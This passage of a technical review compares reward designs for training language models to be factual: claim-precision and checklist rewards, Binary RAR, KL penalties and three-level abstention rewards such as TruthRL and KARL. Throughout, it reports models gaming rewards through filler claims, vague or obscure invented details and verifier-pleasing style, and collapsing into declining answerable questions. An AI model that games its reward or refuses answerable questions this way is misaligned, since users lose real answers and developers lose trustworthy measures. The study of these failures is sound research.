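The win rate did not restore detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's long answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. If so, the judge's choices didn't measure informativeness separately from accuracy. Adding a win rate to the precision reward also left the number of supported claims almost unchanged in Chen and colleagues' experiments, at 29.0 compared with 30.0. A pairwise judge can apparently keep answers on topic without making them more detailed.

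The claim-count ratio made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy of the three penalties on every long-answer benchmark. This is likely because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under an all-or-nothing accuracy score, adding more errors to an answer that already contains one doesn't lower its accuracy score, but each new claim raises the ratio. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids this exploit by counting only supported claims. The poor result is a stronger argument against counting unverified claims than against rewarding detail in general.

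### A checklist of facts the model already knows

Rewarding the number of supported claims treats them all as equally useful. KLCF, a method from Li and colleagues at Baidu, instead rewards facts on a checklist. To build the checklist, they ask the base model each training question eight times, split the answers into claims, check the claims against Wikipedia, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. The remaining items are facts that the model can already produce. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the checklist has about 11 items per question.

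During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist. If C facts are stated correctly, X are contradicted and M are missing, then

checklist recall = C / (C + X + M)

checklist precision = C / (C + X).

An answer that states six of 11 facts correctly, gets one wrong and omits four has a recall of 55% and a precision of 86%. Since an answer will also contain claims that aren't on the checklist, a truthfulness model scores every claim from 0 to 1, and the reward includes the average. Li and colleagues train this model on the verified and refuted claims from the first stage. It was right about 83% of the time on a balanced test. The main reward is

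¼ × checklist recall + ¼ × checklist precision + ½ × truthfulness.

The reward also includes a preference-model score with a weight of 0.1 and penalties for bad formatting and for answers longer than 850 tokens. Because the method needs no searches during training, computing rewards takes 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore. Preparing the checklists and models takes about 20 hours beforehand.

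KLCF makes padding less attractive than a plain precision reward does. With 11 items on the checklist, stating one more of them correctly raises the recall part of the reward by about 0.023. Safe but irrelevant claims can still raise the truthfulness term, because it is an average, but the gain is much smaller. In a 40-claim answer with an average truthfulness of 0.90, a filler claim that scores 0.99 adds only about 0.001.

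Li and colleagues compared KLCF with simpler rewards, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and using the same training algorithm. They tested the resulting models on LongFact, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers on accuracy and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | Factual precision | Recall, K = 64 | F1@64 | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.0% | 40.3% | 50.7% | – |
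| FActScore | 78.0% | 40.6% | 50.4% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| KLCF | 78.3% | 66.8% | 69.2% | 79.3% |

The second and third rows support the view that the reward causes the problem. Adding a claim count raised recall by almost 25 points and reduced precision by 2.3. KLCF achieved similar recall without that loss of precision. But the simple count accounted for nearly all of the improvement in F1@64, and the checklist added less than a point. KLCF's higher win rate is weak evidence that its facts were better chosen, but F1@64 can't show this because, like the simple count, it only counts supported claims.

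KLCF had its largest effect when training started from the base model, without an earlier imitation stage. Precision on LongFact rose from 68.5% to 70.4% and recall from 61.4% to 77.6%, with a win rate of 94.6%. The win rate may partly reflect length, because answers grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during this training and judges tend to favor longer answers. The same 72-billion-parameter model labelled the training claims and scored the test answers, so the model trained with KLCF may have learned some of the labelling model's mistakes.

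By design, the checklist can only reward facts that the base model produced in at least one of its eight attempts. If none of those attempts mentions the event that made someone famous, the checklist doesn't penalize leaving it out. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it knows, not to learn new facts. They suggest adding retrieved or human-written facts where the model's own facts aren't enough.

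### When coverage is the only reward

A model that can read sources while answering doesn't face this limit, because the checklist can come from the sources. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called RioRAG that retrieves web pages, extracts short facts from them and merges these into one checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, multiplied by a factor that shrinks once the answer exceeds a set length.

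On LongFact, RioRAG covered 72.8% of the reference facts, compared with 49.6% for a model that received the pages without extra training and 62.8% for one trained with DPO. On the RAGChecker benchmark, its hallucination score was 20.9%, compared with 37.0% without the extra training. The reward doesn't penalise false claims, but hallucination probably fell because the easiest way to cover the reward's list of facts is to repeat what the pages say. Without the length factor, the model wrote much longer answers for almost no gain in reward, and its coverage on LongFact was only 56.2%.

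Coverage is a riskier target when the model answers from memory. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to satisfy checklists of what a good answer should contain. The answers became more complete, but also longer, less accurate and more padded with unnecessary material. On medical questions, a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6% of the time. Here the model gains reward by saying too much, which is the opposite of the problem with precision.

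Ryu and colleagues fixed this with a reward called FORK. It splits an answer into sentence-sized units and counts a unit as correct only if its facts are right and the answer needs it. To measure need, a grader matches units to checklist items. Each item has one credit, which all the units that address it share equally, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. The grader then sets a minimum number of credits for a unit to count as necessary. If P is the share of units that pass both tests and R is the coverage of the checklist, the reward is

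(1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R),

where a β above 1 gives more weight to coverage and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision.

With this reward, the win rate on the same medical questions was 68.0%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, it was 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for the coverage reward. Answers were less than half as long but had similar coverage.

FORK deals with filler more directly than Chen and colleagues' reward. Adding ten filler claims to the full ten-claim example raises ordinary precision from 71.1% to 85.1%. If claims count only when they are both correct and necessary, the same padding lowers precision to 35.6%, assuming the original ten are all necessary. The grader is the weak point, because Ryu and colleagues found that candidate graders agreed with stronger models only moderately about which units were necessary, though more closely about which were correct.

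### New terms, new exploits and new weights

One objection is that each added term gives a model something new to exploit. The detail term in Chen and colleagues' reward led to general facts, the claim-count ratio led to errors, and coverage rewards led to padding. A relevance judge may score long, confident or vague answers too highly.

Even a small reward term can disrupt training if it is easier to satisfy than the other terms. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a report on a medical search agent, describes training with a reward for correctness and a small one for format. The format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. When the developers gave the format reward only to correct answers, both scores improved.

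When a reward adds its terms together, a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another, so ten filler claims can outweigh a lost comparison. A conditional reward prevents this by making one quality a requirement for the other. The harmonic mean in FORK is less strict, but it stays low if either precision or coverage is very low. A developer could give credit for detail only when an answer passes the relevance check, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

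The objection about weights is harder to answer. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much reward as 10 points of precision. Doubling the number of supported claims in a long answer adds as much as about 7 points with λ at 0.1, and 0.7 with λ at 0.01. Choosing these weights requires a judgement about what readers want, and the right values for a medical assistant will differ from those for a brainstorming tool. The effective weights can also change during training. Chen and colleagues' algorithm compares four answers to the same question, so if all four win or all four lose against the base model, the relevance term has no effect on what the model learns.

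Still, a developer who rewards precision alone is also choosing weights, because the weights for detail and relevance are then zero. Choosing K in F1@K is a similar decision. An explicit weight is at least easy to see and change. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the average length of answers fell from 110 to 75. The longer answers were also more factual, because the additional text came from the passages.

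Li and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on how the rewards are weighted. They trained the 14-billion-parameter base model with several sets of weights and tested it on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and on Factory.

| Weights (checklist recall, checklist precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall, K = 32 | Factory precision | Factory win rate |
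|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.5% | 66.1% | 30.2% | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 42.4% | 67.8% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 55.2% | 68.1% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 67.9% | 43.4% | 43.5% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The balanced weights in the middle row improved on the base model in every column, which is good evidence that the base model still had room to improve on both measures. Beyond that point, higher precision on LongWiki came with lower recall. A better reward can therefore remove only part of the trade-off.

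On Factory, the judge favoured less precise models. It most often preferred the model trained on the checklist alone, which was less accurate than the base model, and least often preferred the most accurate model, which was right about half the time. A developer who tuned the weights to maximise the win rate would choose the least accurate model in the table.

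## The case for an all-or-nothing accuracy reward

A composite reward needs weights, and a model can game each of its terms. Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 instead propose Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer 1 if nothing in it contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. It leaves out the judge's rating that had made long answers less accurate in their control run. It also gives no credit for detail, relevance or style. The KL penalty is meant to preserve those qualities by keeping the model close to a starting model that already writes well.

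The case for an all-or-nothing reward is that partial credit makes a factuality reward easy to game. Under a precision reward, a model gains a little for each filler claim and for each change of wording that happens to raise the verifier's score. Under an all-or-nothing reward, filler can't make up for an error, and a change of wording adds nothing unless it changes the verdict. All-or-nothing rewards had already worked well for mathematics and programming.

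### Checking the whole answer at once

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select WildChat questions whose existing answers contained checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google using each existing answer and stored up to ten of the resulting web pages, dropping any question with fewer than three. During training, a search component selected the eight passages from these pages that best matched the model's new answer. Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, then checked the whole answer against these passages for contradictions. Skipping the claim-splitting step made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

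An answer passes if the passages support it, and it can also include information they don't mention, which VeriScore would count as unsupported. The difference is large because search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues' annotators found that 55% of claims were supported and 2.8% were contradicted. If those rates applied independently to each claim in a 30-claim answer, the answer would have a 43% chance of containing no contradicted claims, but almost no chance of having every claim supported. A reward that required full support would nearly always be zero, so the model would learn very little from it.

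This leniency lets an invented detail pass if the stored pages don't cover it. The pages match an older answer, so they may contain little about anything new, and all the claims in a long answer share the same eight passages. A model could therefore learn to invent details too obscure to contradict. The results suggest that this was not the main effect, because the models still improved greatly in the final tests, which counted only supported claims as correct.

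### Why the reward alone favours silence

The chance that an answer is flawless falls quickly as the answer gets longer. The table uses the earlier ten-claim example and assumes the claims are independent.

| Claims stated | Factual precision | Chance that every claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 65.7% |
| 8 | 80.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 71.1% | 1.7% |

Adding a claim with probability p of being true multiplies the chance that the whole answer is correct by p. Even a certain claim therefore can't raise the expected reward, which removes the incentive to pad. The ten filler claims that raised the full answer's precision earlier would reduce its chance of being entirely correct by about a tenth.

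The all-or-nothing reward also removes any incentive to include useful claims. Under the verifier's instructions, omitting information is not an error, so an answer with no claims always passes, as does "I don't know". The reward still favors vagueness too. Replacing the weakest claim with a vaguer one that is 95% likely to be true triples the chance of a flawless answer, from 1.7% to 5.2%. The reward itself does nothing to stop models from cheating by giving vaguer or shorter answers, although Chen and colleagues say in a plain-language summary of their work that models can't do this.

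Another drawback is that the reward scores a nearly perfect answer the same as a hopeless one. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, and Chen and colleagues sampled eight per question. If each had a 1.7% chance of passing, all eight would fail about 87% of the time, and the model would then learn nothing about accuracy from that group. The lenient verifier helps by letting more answers pass.

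### What the KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty gives the model a reason to keep writing detailed answers. Let a(y) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y) / a(y)).

Now define another distribution,

p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

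β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so p is the best solution. Rafailov and colleagues gave this solution for any reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes rewards that are either 0 or 1. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for every flawless answer by the same factor, exp(1/β) / Z. If the starting model was twice as likely to write one flawless answer as another, the ideal trained model is too. As β approaches zero, the probability of a flawed answer also approaches zero, leaving the starting model restricted to its flawless answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

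The ideal solution therefore doesn't penalise a flawless answer for being long. Answers still become shorter on average, because short ones are more often flawless. Suppose that the starting model writes short answers 20% of the time and long ones 80% of the time, and that 90% of the short answers and 10% of the long ones are flawless. Then

short and flawless: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

long and flawless: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

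short share of flawless answers: 0.18 / 0.26 = 69%.

The filtered model writes short answers 69% of the time instead of 20%, even though neither the reward nor the penalty directly favours brevity. The penalty preserves the relative frequencies of flawless answers, but the typical answer can still become less detailed.

A real model may not be able to reach this ideal, because it would need to know which of its claims are false to remove exactly its flawed answers. Dymetman shows what can go wrong in a tiny example, where a model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns the reward if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify. But the model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't compare the last with the first. With β at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, which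 for a chatbot would be the equivalent of a short, safe reply. The same model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but only by more often writing sequences whose first and last symbols differ.

### Results for long answers

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models with Binary RAR and, for comparison, with a precision reward based on VeriScore. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, is a chat test judged by a language model.

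| | Qwen3-8B: start | Precision reward | Binary RAR | Qwen3-4B: start | Precision reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

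For the 8B model, Binary RAR's main advantage was that its answers stayed appealing. It reduced false claims only slightly more than the precision reward did, and part of that difference may come from longer training. Chen and colleagues stopped the precision runs after 1,000 steps, about half the usual number, because general abilities were getting worse. For the 4B model, Binary RAR was also clearly more accurate.

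The 8B model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Dropping claims at random would have removed nearly five correct ones, so the model was selective. We can't tell from these averages whether it kept the same correct facts or replaced some with easier ones. More than two thirds of the starting model's claims were wrong, so it could cut many without losing correct ones. A more knowledgeable model has fewer false claims to cut, so the same reward might make it drop more true ones.

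On AlpacaEval, without the usual adjustment for length, the trained model's shorter answers won 59.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% before training. This result may not carry over to every measure of quality. When *Only Say What You Know* later retrained models with this reward, Qwen3-8B's average F1@K hardly changed, though Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 61.5% to 68.1%.

### Declining short questions

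The same reward applies to questions with one-line answers, where it gives full marks for "I don't know". Chen and colleagues tested this on PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They told the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. The shares below for Qwen3-8B follow from the paper's error rates and the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted.

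| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, after | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, after | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model's correct answers fell by 2.4 points and its wrong answers by 44.4. On GPQA, they fell by 4.6 and 21.7 points, a less favourable trade but one that many users would still accept. When the model had to guess, it was slightly more accurate than before training on both tests, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

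These results also show how far a real model is from the filtered one. If the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, incorrectly 70% and declines 10%, the filtered model would answer correctly 67% of the time and decline the rest. But a model can't do this on a new question unless it can tell which of its possible answers is right. Accuracy on forced guesses rose by less than a point, which suggests that training mostly taught the model when to stop guessing.

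How often a model declines after training should also depend on how often it declined before. If the starting model in this example had declined 30% of the time and been wrong 50% of the time, the filtered model would decline 60% of the time instead of 33%. Qwen3-8B rarely declined at first, which may have helped keep it from learning to decline most questions under this reward.

### Testing the parts of the reward

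Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards, and all of them made the model's answers less appealing. The one most similar to the all-or-nothing reward used the same verifier, but with a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. Since the two rewards differ mainly in their scale, this is good evidence that partial credit causes some of the problem.

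Another reward was the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. Under this reward, the model produced true but less relevant statements, so a lenient standard of evidence doesn't prevent padding when each claim is rewarded separately.

The third gave full marks to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 50%. Chen and colleagues found that it was still sensitive to style, but this is little evidence about an all-or-nothing rule, because an answer with half its claims unsupported could still get full marks.

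None of these versions required support for every claim. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this stricter rule in *From Refuse to Richness* by giving an answer one point only if it contained no unsupported or contradicted sentences. They measured coverage with a checklist of key points for each question. The table shows results before and after training.

| | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
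|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported sentence | 21.4% → 41.2% | 20.6% → 51.2% |
| Coverage of key points | 45.9% → 33.4% | 36.4% → 16.3% |
| Factual sentences per answer | 16.0 → 11.7 | 19.4 → 8.6 |
| Creative-writing win rate | 20.8% → 10.8% | 4.6% → 1.6% |

In early runs with the Llama model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Even with the penalty, the model's answers contained much less information.

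The average overstates the loss of coverage for Qwen. Much of the drop comes from biographies written without reference documents, where coverage fell from 39% to 4%. Every other trained version of Qwen also fell below 5% there, including one rewarded only for coverage, so the all-or-nothing rule can't be the whole explanation. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen's coverage fell from 48% to 43%, while Llama's fell more seriously, from 47% to 29%.

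Wang and colleagues got a better balance by giving the all-or-nothing score 50% of the weight, checklist coverage 40% and a relevance comparison 10%. With this reward, 38.2% of Llama's answers had no unsupported sentences, and coverage reached 46.1%. The reward keeps the all-or-nothing score but brings back the weights that Binary RAR was meant to avoid.

These results suggest a risk in the stricter rule, but they don't test Binary RAR directly. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate three times as high, and their published training settings include no KL coefficient. If they trained without a KL penalty, nothing in the reward would have favoured a detailed flawless answer over a brief one.

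### Whether the reward or the anchor does the work

Binary RAR can also fail when the KL penalty is too weak. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a coefficient of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, which contained fewer false claims but scored worse on AlpacaEval. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. This test presumably used Qwen3-4B, since the main 4B run used 0.003, while the 8B model trained successfully at 0.001. The right coefficient therefore seems to depend on the model.

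The formula for the ideal solution doesn't predict this. In the earlier example with short and long answers, a β of about 0.31 is enough to make 90% of answers flawless. At either 0.001 or 0.003, the ideal solution is practically the filtered model. GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes the comparison inexact, but the collapse still shows that the theorem poorly predicts what a real model does under a weak penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few outputs, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune it carefully.

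The theorem also doesn't explain why Binary RAR did better than a precision reward. With a perfect verifier, every flawless answer has a precision of 100%, so a precision reward would also multiply the probabilities of all flawless answers by the same factor. With a small enough β, both rewards lead to the same filtered model. Binary RAR's advantage must come from something the theorem leaves out. Partial credit may steer a model towards vague or padded answers while it still makes mistakes, and VeriScore may lower the reward for true claims that its search can't confirm.

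The choice of reward does seem to matter when the penalty is the same. With a penalty of 0.001, the 8B model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points under the precision reward and by 0.8 under Binary RAR. But the 4B model, trained with a stronger penalty of 0.003, lost only 3.3 points under the precision reward, while its false-claim rate fell by 19.3 points, nearly as much as the 8B model's 21.3. A stronger penalty might therefore prevent much of the damage that partial credit seems to cause in the 8B comparison. Since the two models also differ in size, the clearest test would be to train the 8B model with the precision reward and a penalty of 0.003.

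## The case for rewarding abstention

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. Other researchers agree that a model should decline a question when it doesn't know the answer, but they score abstaining below a correct answer and above a wrong one. The sizes of these two gaps determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

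Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and a revised paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that models keep guessing partly because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they listed in 2025 marked each answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers use scores from such tests to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring those that lead to guessing.

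### When answering pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a short question has probability p of being correct. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including declining to answer, scores 0. Guessing therefore scores p on average, which is better than declining however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always scores zero.

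If a wrong answer instead costs one point, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above one half. Kalai and colleagues generalise this to any threshold t by setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be correct earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one that is 70% likely to be correct loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) Awarding 1 for a correct answer, t for declining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. On that scale, Binary RAR sets t at 1.

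No single threshold suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They also want open rubrics added to the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

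The evidence comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under ordinary grading, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. With open rubrics, GPT-5-mini becomes more accurate than o4-mini. In another test, each of four leading 2025 models answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

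### Training with three levels of reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned the one-point penalty into a training reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. It used GRPO, which compares the reward for each sampled answer with the average for its group. Suppose the model gives two answers to the same question, one wrong and one "I don't know". If the reward were +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, both would score −1, neither would beat the average, and the model would learn nothing from them. With the three-level reward, they score −1 and 0. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the error less likely.

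Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages over all four, with the abstention rates worked out from the other two columns.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
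| From memory: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. With documents, the three-level reward produced 7.8 points fewer correct answers but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

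On CRAG, when the model was given documents, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and abstentions rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. The model also abstained on the right questions, declining 84.5% of a hard subset that almost no method could answer. The model trained with two reward levels got nearly all of that subset wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so r values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds for p of 25%, 50% and 75%.

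| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, replacing 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 of wrong ones. About 63% of the replaced answers were therefore correct, in the middle of the 50–75% range that the theory predicts. The increase from −0.5 to 0 fits the theory less well, since only about 13% of the answers it replaced were correct, below the predicted 25–50%.

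The older way to teach abstention is to train the model on examples of it. R-Tuning finds questions the model can't answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. In Wei and colleagues' tests, where models answered from memory, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong about equally often after either method (11.3% with R-Tuning and 12.9% with TruthRL), but it gave almost twice as many correct answers after TruthRL (18.6% against 9.8%). R-Tuning also led Llama to decline 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, most of which it could solve before, compared with 2.7% after TruthRL.

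### How training can end in refusing everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from memory, using the Natural Questions dataset. The model soon began to decline questions it could have answered, and in the run with the smallest batch size, 64 questions, it ended up declining every question. Once every sampled answer is "I don't know", all the answers earn the same reward, so there is no difference in reward for the model to learn from. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

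The table shows how this happens in groups of four sampled answers. It gives one abstention's score minus the group's average. The last column instead uses the reward that Gao and colleagues propose, explained below.

| Sampled answers | Three-level reward | KARL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | −0.25 | −1.00 |
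| 4 abstentions | 0 | 0 |

Under the three-level reward, abstaining earns more than the group average whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most of the mixed groups containing an abstention had no correct answer. Training therefore reinforces "I don't know" much more often than it discourages it. A correct answer would earn more, but the model has to produce one before training can reinforce it.

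This doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it can answer reliably, or why the KL penalty doesn't stop it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, address both points. Let a be the probability that the model answers instead of declining, and write it as

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)),

where v is a number that training adjusts. If answering earns m points on average, the combined force of the reward and the KL penalty on v is

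a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where v₀ is the starting value and β the strength of the penalty. The first term in the brackets is the reward's push and the second is the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. As the model approaches total refusal, the reward and the KL penalty both stop having any effect.

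Suppose a model initially answers 88% of the time and loses 0.4 points per answer on average, and β is 0.01. The two forces balance only when v has fallen by 40, and by then the model answers less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. This problem doesn't show in the training curve, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero.

If each question had its own v, the model would learn to decline only the hard questions. But a real model uses largely the same parameters for every question, so whatever makes "I don't know" more likely on hard questions can make it more likely on easy ones too. Che and colleagues prove that collapse requires this sharing. It also requires that abstention be an action the model chooses during training and that answering everything lose points on average.

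They tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions built to meet the last condition. On 500 questions from the easy group, the median probability of answering fell from about 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to respond. In a control run that left out the rewards from the hard questions, the probability of answering stayed at 1.

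A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it started answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Gao and colleagues describe the trap as irreversible, but this run suggests that some models can escape it after very long training. Che and colleagues' two models came from the same family, and both chose with their first word whether to answer or refuse. In ordinary training a refusal can take many forms, so it remains uncertain how often models would collapse as quickly.

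Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoided collapse because answering every training question probably didn't lose points overall. The starting scores partly support this. With documents, Llama began with more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG (48.8% against 43.5%), while in Gao and colleagues' experiment it began with fewer (38.7% against 55.3%). But without documents, Qwen began with far fewer correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG (30.6% against 48.1%), and TruthRL left it declining two thirds of the questions, not all of them. A model that starts with more wrong answers than correct ones can therefore collapse, but evidently doesn't always do so.

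GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If a group contains three abstentions and one wrong answer, and the penalty is 3, the rewards are −3, 0, 0 and 0. The original GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the wrong answer a score of −1.73. With a penalty of 1, the score is also −1.73, and a correct answer in its place would get +1.73. When answers are rare, an error therefore counts as much against the model as a correct answer counts for it, whatever penalty the developer set, and a confidence threshold meant to be 75% becomes 50%. Skipping the division avoids this problem but doesn't prevent the collapse.

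### Keeping the model answering

KARL sets the reward for abstaining separately for each group of sampled answers. If any answer in the group is correct, the model can apparently answer the question, so abstaining scores −1, the same as an error. If none is correct, abstaining scores +1. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar, using 256 answers sampled before training to decide which questions the model couldn't answer, but this didn't help. They suspected that their labels went out of date as the model learned, whereas KARL updates its labels with every group.

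That alone doesn't avoid the trap, because groups with no correct answer now push towards abstention even more strongly. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use ordinary grading, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no correct answer on those questions have no effect. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. The table below gives the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers on Natural Questions.

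| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Ordinary grading | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0 |
| Three-level reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

For both Llama and Qwen, KARL is the only trained version that gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the starting model while still abstaining. Whether it improves on the three-level reward depends on how much a wrong answer counts against the model. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, Llama scores 26.0 with KARL and 23.4 with the three-level reward, but Qwen scores only 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the three-level reward. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because they use a reliability score, taken from earlier work, that penalises heavy abstention.

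The mixture of grading methods in the first stage matters because a model can get stuck either always abstaining or never abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used ordinary grading for every question in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because no sampled group contained an abstention to reward.

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training altogether. Their model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

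2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The last part, known as the Brier score, is highest on average when c equals the true probability of being correct. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose reported confidence is too low, so the same model can serve a cautious medical tool and a quiz game.

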